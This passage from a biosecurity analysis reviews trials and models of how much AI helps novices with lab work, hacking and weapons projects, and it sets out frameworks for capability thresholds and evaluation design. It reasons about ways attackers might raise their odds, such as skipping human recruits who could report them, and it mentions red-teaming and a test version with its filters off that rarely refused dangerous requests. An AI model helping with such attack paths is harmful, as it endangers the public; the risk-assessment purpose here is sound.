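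Test questions also leave out part of the novice's work, because an expert has usually written them in the correct terms and included the relevant facts. In a real experiment, the novice has to notice which facts are relevant and describe them. A laser builder who didn't know that the length of a lead mattered would not have thought to mention it to an AI assistant.

Mistakes also do more harm in a laboratory than in a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong instruction can ruin several days of work and leave the person unsure whether the advice or their own technique was to blame. The people without AI also had a better substitute for it in the laboratory, where videos could show them what to do, than they had for obscure written questions.

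The gap also appears when AI agents operate equipment themselves, so human clumsiness can't fully explain it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which AI agents planned experiments, ran an atomic-force microscope and analysed the results. A model's skill at answering questions about the subject did not reliably predict how well it did the laboratory work.

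### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

An earlier, much smaller trial gave a more encouraging result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

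Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the internet group, but they describe only two successes, one on the first attempt and one later.

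The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so it is hard to know what either group would have achieved alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their study was too small to settle the question, and suggest that researchers may learn more from watching how people go wrong than from seeking a statistically significant total.

The researchers' observations are more useful than the count. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. People found it distracting and went back to reading. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this error, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the trial, points out that confident mistakes about equipment can waste hours and tempt a beginner into unsafe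 improvisation.

Active Site's participants seem to have suffered more from mistakes a beginner can't spot, such as the wrong supplies for assembling DNA, than from ones that are easy to notice, such as an invented button.

### Government tests

The British government has run similar tests but published few details. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers models released up to that October. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of people with only the internet of writing workable laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The confidence interval, 2.8 to 7.9, excludes a small effect. The institute confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of the AI-generated instructions was feasible.

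News coverage described this result as people being almost five times as likely to succeed, which is only accurate when success is rare. To use invented figures, if 20 percent of the internet group had written workable instructions, odds 4.7 times as high would mean 54 percent of the AI group had, or 2.7 times as many people. Participants also only wrote plans, and although the laboratory check shows that some such plans are sound, it doesn't show that the novices who wrote them could have carried them out.

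The institute has also watched people do the physical work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". A wet lab is one where people handle liquids and biological samples. The conclusion may well be true, but novices without AI also succeeded at such tasks in Active Site's trial. Without a success rate for a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the AI helped. The institute said it hoped to publish more of this work.

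### How far models have moved since

All of these results concern models that developers have since replaced.

| Source | Models | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 (2024) | Routine laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without, at the first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models | Core laboratory sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
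| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 models | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% with AI, 5% without |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models up to October 2025 | Writing laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds |

Companies release new models faster than researchers can run good trials. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The researcher proposes a new trial about every six months, which would not keep up with every release but would show whether the quicker written tests still predict laboratory performance. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial as models change.

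No one has yet published a hands-on trial with the latest models, so the best clues come from tests of the models themselves. In September 2026 a start-up called Gamow Labs tested how well AI agents choose the next experiment. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave each agent the information the scientists had at the time, and scored its choice against theirs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both far newer than any model in the trials above, met about 41 percent of the scoring criteria.

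Those scores could be too harsh, because a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely picked the right next step, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert user can supply such a hint but a novice usually can't, so a model like this may help an expert more than a beginner, even though the beginner has more to learn.

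Developers are working on this weakness. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw results, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models get good at interpreting a beginner's confusing results, they could help beginners find errors, a task on which the 2025 participants got little help from them.

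In an earlier project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a simple laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. A model can evidently make progress using the results of physical work it cannot do itself. But the project tested the model's ideas, not whether a novice could carry them out.

AI still seems to help professional scientists less with experiments than with the rest of their work, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* for Scientific American. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* judges that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for non-experts, and calls the evidence on AI's help with laboratory tasks mixed. It adds that experts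 in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in what they know. These experts already have hands-on skill, and none of the trials above included them.

### When nobody needs hands

A disappointing result can quickly go out of date when AI can take over the whole job, as in computer hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial that RAND ran with 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. AI gave no statistically significant uplift. Participants generally struggled even with it, and they almost never solved the harder challenges.

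RAND then tested AI agents on such problems. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded that by April 2026, about three months after the trial ended, AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Agents could now do the work for people no more skilled than the trial's participants.

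Biology still needs a person or machine to do the physical work, so the Active Site result should last longer than that. How much longer depends partly on whether a novice can get the work done by others. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary that compares the trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues, raises the possibility that a novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of hands-on skill would then hardly matter, but someone with a dangerous plan would have to get it past people who might ask what it is for.

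## Estimating the uplift from an AI-written plan

Nobody can ethically run a trial in which people use an AI-written plan to build a real weapon, so researchers have to combine evidence about the separate stages to estimate how much such a plan adds. The estimate will be partly guesswork, but calculating it helps show which guesses affect it most.

### A chain of four chances

The path from plan to working machine has four stages if finding the errors counts as part of the build. Suppose that a stranger has a 60 percent chance of having a sound design. People with a sound design get the parts and tools 30 percent of the time. Half of those finish the build without a serious error, and 60 percent of the finishers get the machine to do its job. With these invented figures, the chance of success is

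0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.054

or 5.4 percent. If an AI system writes a better plan and raises the first chance to 90 percent, success rises to 8.1 percent. That is an uplift of 2.7 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.5. Even a perfect plan would raise success only to 9 percent, about 1.67 times the original figure.

Raising the chance of success at one stage from p to q multiplies the overall chance of success by q/p. Since q can't exceed 1, help at that stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p. In the example, perfect help with parts would multiply it by 3.3, because so many people fail at that stage.

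Experts can misjudge how easily novices find a sound design. Most of Active Site's novices failed at DNA assembly, and many had gone wrong before they did any hands-on work. If bad designs stop people that often, better plans could help more than the example allows.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of completing the later steps stays the same when more people get a sound design, which probably overstates the AI's effect. Of 100 strangers, 60 would have found a sound design anyway, and each has a 9 percent chance of completing the later steps. Another 30 get a sound design only with the AI's help, and they may be less capable. If their chance is only 3 percent, the expected number of successes rises from 5.4 to 6.3, not to 8.1.

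On the other hand, a plan can make the later stages easier. The researchers who built a 3D printer in Muscat redesigned its frame to use bolts because the welded one had warped. An AI system given information about what a builder could buy and do might propose a more forgiving design from the start, and its plan would then also help with the parts and the build.

### An adviser who stays for the build

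A chatbot can keep answering questions after it has written the plan. If its advice raised each of the four chances by a quarter, to 75, 37.5, 62.5 and 75 percent, the chance of success would rise to about 13 percent. That is 2.4 times the original figure and more than a perfect plan could achieve alone. Bad advice also compounds, so an adviser that cut each chance by a tenth would reduce the chance of success by about a third.

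An adviser could be especially useful for finding errors. The 50 percent chance of a good build might break down like this: 80 percent of builders make a serious mistake, and three in eight of those catch and fix it in time. If an adviser doubled that share to three in four, the chance of a good build would be

1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8

This alone would multiply the chance of success by 1.6, nearly as much as a perfect plan would. But a builder who is sure the joint is fine won't ask about it.

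### Trying again

Builders who fail can often start again. If each try has the same chance p of success, and one try doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 5 percent a try, ten tries give about 40 percent.

Real tries are rarely independent. Suppose that half of all builders have a 10 percent chance each time and the other half can never succeed. The average on the first try is still 5 percent, but ten tries give only 33 percent, because repetition doesn't help half the builders. Learning, by contrast, raises the chance of success. A builder whose chance starts at 5 percent and rises by one point with each try has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within ten.

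Danger also limits the number of tries, since a builder who loses control on a first flight may not be able to try again. If every failure has a 20 percent chance of ending the project through injury, arrest or lack of money, the chance of success within ten tries falls from 40 percent to about 19 percent.

AI might help more by making attempts faster than by making each one more likely to succeed. At a 5 percent chance per attempt, a builder has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Raising the chance per attempt to 7 percent, a ratio of 1.4, raises that to 52 percent. Halving the time per attempt instead, so that the builder can fit in twenty, raises it to 64 percent. A trial that counted only first-attempt successes would miss this benefit. In Active Site's trial, AI did seem to speed up cell culture.

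### More people trying

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If 100 people try and each has a 5.4 percent chance, the expected number is 5.4. If AI makes the project look manageable and 300 people try, the expected number rises to 9, even if the chance drops to 3 percent. Something similar happened when the Sonex aircraft kit became easier to build and attracted less-skilled builders. Total harm can therefore rise even as the average attacker becomes less competent, and some failed attempts will also hurt people.

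A trial can't measure this effect, because the researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to build. Company records help only a little. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse and work on conventional weapons. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to count attempts. Its records also wouldn't cover people who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer.

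AI could also reduce the number of attempts. Its honest answers might persuade some people that a project is hopeless, and others may avoid using it because a company can read what they type. Nobody knows how these effects compare with the encouragement AI gives, so the number of attempts is perhaps the weakest part of any estimate.

### Adjusting the aviation record

Records of home-built aircraft could supply some of the missing figures, but several differences would make a weapon builder's chance of success higher or lower than an aircraft builder's.

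| Difference from building an aircraft | Effect on a weapon builder's chance |
|---|---|
| The device may need to work only once | Higher |
| Partial success may be enough to do harm | Higher |
| The project may be much smaller | Higher |
| No manufacturer sells an openly supported kit | Lower |
| The builder has to hide purchases | Lower |
| The builder can't test openly | Lower |
| Few people can be asked for help | Lower |

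A finished machine is much more likely to succeed if it has to work only once. One that fails in 1 percent of uses has a 99 percent chance of working in a single use, but only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure.

For aircraft, however, most projects that fail do so before the first flight. A lower standard of reliability helps those projects only if it makes the aircraft easier to build. It often would, since a cruder machine may take fewer parts and hours, so the builder has less time to run out of money or lose interest.

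Partial success also counts for more with weapons than with aircraft, which fail if they can't fly. A weapon that falls well short of its maker's plans may still kill people. North Korea's first nuclear test, for example, was disappointing but still produced a nuclear explosion.

Secrecy lowers the estimated uplift at several stages. Its effect on obtaining parts depends on whether they are ordinary goods or things that sellers and officials watch. Its effect on testing is probably more general. A builder who is afraid to test has to find errors by inspection or discover them in use.

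An AI system may help someone in hiding more than it helps a hobbyist, who could get advice from a club instead. But Active Site's participants could not ask anyone for technical help either, and AI still had no clear effect on how many of them finished.

Combining these adjustments gives a range too wide to be useful. If the looser requirements multiply the chance of success by 1 to 3, and secrecy multiplies it by 0.1 to 1, an aviation success rate of 30 percent would translate into anything from 3 to 90 percent.

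### Using other people's skill

A builder who lacks a skill can recruit someone who has it, as Aum Shinrikyo did with people who had scientific training. A skilled partner can raise the chances of success at several stages at once. But anyone the builder approaches may refuse or go to the police. If one person in five would report the request, a builder who has to ask three people before one agrees has about an even chance of avoiding a report.

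AI could increase the danger without being better than a human expert. If mediocre AI advice lets an attacker avoid recruiting anyone, it also removes the chance that a recruit will inform on them. Trials that measure only technical success would not detect this effect.

Ready-made parts can also make up for missing skill, as they do in aircraft kits, but only if someone makes the part and will sell it to the builder. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. If only 30 percent of people can get past that barrier, perfect advice on everything else can't raise the overall success rate above 30 percent.

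A builder can also pay others to do the work, which can go well when they are skilled and willing. In the project described in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a laboratory procedure, and scientists carried them out without giving it any scientific guidance. The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original, though the gain is specific to that set-up.

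Those scientists knew what the project was for. A contractor who doesn't know may misjudge which details matter, as a builder with only a circuit diagram does. A contractor who finds out may call the police.

### Help for experts and help for novices

Some people argue that safety researchers should worry more about experts than about novices. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a new model first. By the time novices succeed in trials, people with some of the skills may have had dangerous help for years. Some past attackers were also trained. Aum had scientists, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher, who died before he could stand trial.

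The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale, that is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. If such an expert would succeed 30 percent of the time, novices would produce as many expected successes if each had a one in 5,000 chance. This assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do it, which may be wrong, since access to dangerous materials could make an attack more tempting.

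These arguments are compatible, because one is about who becomes dangerous first and the other is about which group does more harm in total. The people in between may matter most. Someone with a relevant degree might have a 90 percent chance of passing each of three stages but only a 10 percent chance of passing the fourth, for an overall success rate of about 7 percent. If AI raises the weak stage to 50 percent, overall success rises to 36 percent. A novice with the same weak stage and a 30 percent chance at each of the other three would also get a fivefold increase, but only from 0.3 to 1.4 percent.

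### Robots as hands

Robots may eventually make trained hands unnecessary for some work. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports results for ten simulated household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

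Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. No model could reliably load a dishwasher, and none got a single piece of laundry to stay in the washing machine. The chance of finishing a real project therefore depends on which steps it includes. A robot might get through ten easy steps every time, but a single step like the laundry would stop it. Assuming a 61 percent success rate for every step, which gives less than a 1 percent chance of completing ten, is a poor guide to a real project.

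Robots in the real world are improving quickly too. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robotics company XDOF had language models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded in 41.2 percent. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI model had done before in this test.

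How well a model can operate a robot also depends on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to handle the movements.

Laboratory robots have an easier job than humanoids, because engineers can build them for a few operations. In the project with GPT-5, a robot that took instructions in plain English carried out both the standard procedure and an improved one. The improvement was 2.1-fold when the robot did the work and 2.4-fold when the scientists did. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. The lower yield hardly matters for comparing two procedures, but it could matter a lot to someone who needs the product.

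OpenAI has also begun to test how much of a laboratory project a model can run alone. Stephen Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan several weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. For now, a robot can replace hands-on skill only for someone with access to one. A stranger with a plan would usually have to find a laboratory with a robot and persuade its staff to run the work.

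### How developers define novice uplift

AI developers have to decide how to release their models before anyone has good estimates of uplift. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe the protections a model needs once it reaches them.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to do catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one, CB-2, if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

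OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the second of its three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so both companies have in mind someone more like Active Site's participants than a random member of the public. A model is in the third tier if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use tools and equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish with no person involved.

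Neither definition gives a figure for "significant" or "meaningful" help, so a rise from 5.4 to 8.1 percent might or might not qualify.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic, for its upper threshold, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose that 2 percent of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 5 percent with an older AI model that anyone can download, and 6 percent with a new one. The new model's uplift is four percentage points over the tools of 2021, but only one over the older model. The larger figure is better for judging how much danger AI has added overall, and the smaller one for judging what withholding the new model would prevent. If developers compared each model only with the one before it, a series of models that each added one point would look harmless.

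The frameworks are flexible about evidence. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has reached a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. OpenAI starts with automated tests of abilities that should accompany the dangerous one. A poor score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but a good score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then makes an overall judgement that also considers outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several tests on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

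The burden of proof has shifted since 2024. That year, OpenAI argued that its o1-preview model fell short of the threshold partly because creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. A year later, companies were adding protections because they could no longer rule out uplift. Anthropic gave this reason when it released Claude Opus 4. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated that product as high-risk without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice.

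This precaution fits Brent and McKelvey's warning that assessments relying on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. It may also be reasonable for someone who thinks Brent and McKelvey overstate the danger, because an unnecessary safeguard blocks some legitimate questions, while a missing one could lead to many deaths. One of the researchers behind Active Site's trial writes for METR that safeguards can take months to develop, so companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

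For the newest models, the harder judgement is whether they can replace scarce experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, with some uncertainty, that the underlying model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, because the model still had several weaknesses that limit its ability to replace such experts.

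MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the evaluations behind this judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Even if three randomly chosen experts all found a model useless, up to 63 percent of such experts could still find it useful, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Experts' detailed reasons can be more informative than a count, but only if the experts thought of the right things to try.

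The thresholds may also change. OpenAI's novice threshold for "High" capability comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses alongside the newer document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model came close to a critical threshold for hacking.

### What a good evaluation would measure

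A realistic evaluation would give the comparison group everything a determined person would use without the new model. Active Site banned outside help, which made the AI's effect easier to isolate but excluded an important alternative to AI, asking other people. Researchers could instead let both groups ask people for help and give only one group AI. A third group with an older, freely available model would show how much of the uplift comes from the new model.

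Measuring each stage separately would make better use of the participants. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, the internet group's rate for Active Site's core sequence, would take about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as the trial had. Detecting a rise from 50 to 70 percent at a single stage would take about 90. Researchers could also start some participants partway through, with the earlier work already done correctly, so that enough people reach the later stages.

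An experiment with a harmless task could also separate the value of the plan from the value of the advice. One group would receive an expert-checked plan, a second would receive the same plan and an AI adviser, and a third would work out its own plan with AI. If the first group did badly, the lack of a sound design was not the main obstacle. If the second did much better than the first, the adviser supplied something the plan lacked.

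Error detection needs its own test, because a count of final successes can't show why people failed. Researchers could plant safe faults, such as a mislabelled part or a wrong step in the instructions, and record how many participants notice each one and how long they take. They should also record false alarms, since an adviser that often flags faults that aren't there would waste people's time. OpenAI's benchmark of routine laboratory tasks tests whether a model can interpret messy results, but not whether a beginner would notice the problem and show the model the right picture.

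The participants should resemble the people of concern. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, which may not make them as persistent as someone committed to an attack, so a bonus for finishing could help. Practice in using AI for laboratory problems, including sending it photographs, would bring them closer to what a capable user could achieve. Experts are harder to compare because they differ so much. A crossover trial, in which each expert does two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, would reduce this problem. The METR article warns that expert trials would still be harder to run, partly because success is difficult to define when the research is new.

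Such trials take too long to fit between a model's completion and its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment that ran from 26 October to 13 November, four days before the public release. The assessors had time to find that an early version, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused one type of dangerous request, and OpenAI had time to correct this, but an eight-week trial with novices would have taken far longer.

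The METR article proposes regular trials, but these would often finish after the models being tested are on sale, so the results would help only if a company can still tighten its safeguards. A company can't take back a model that it has let people download.
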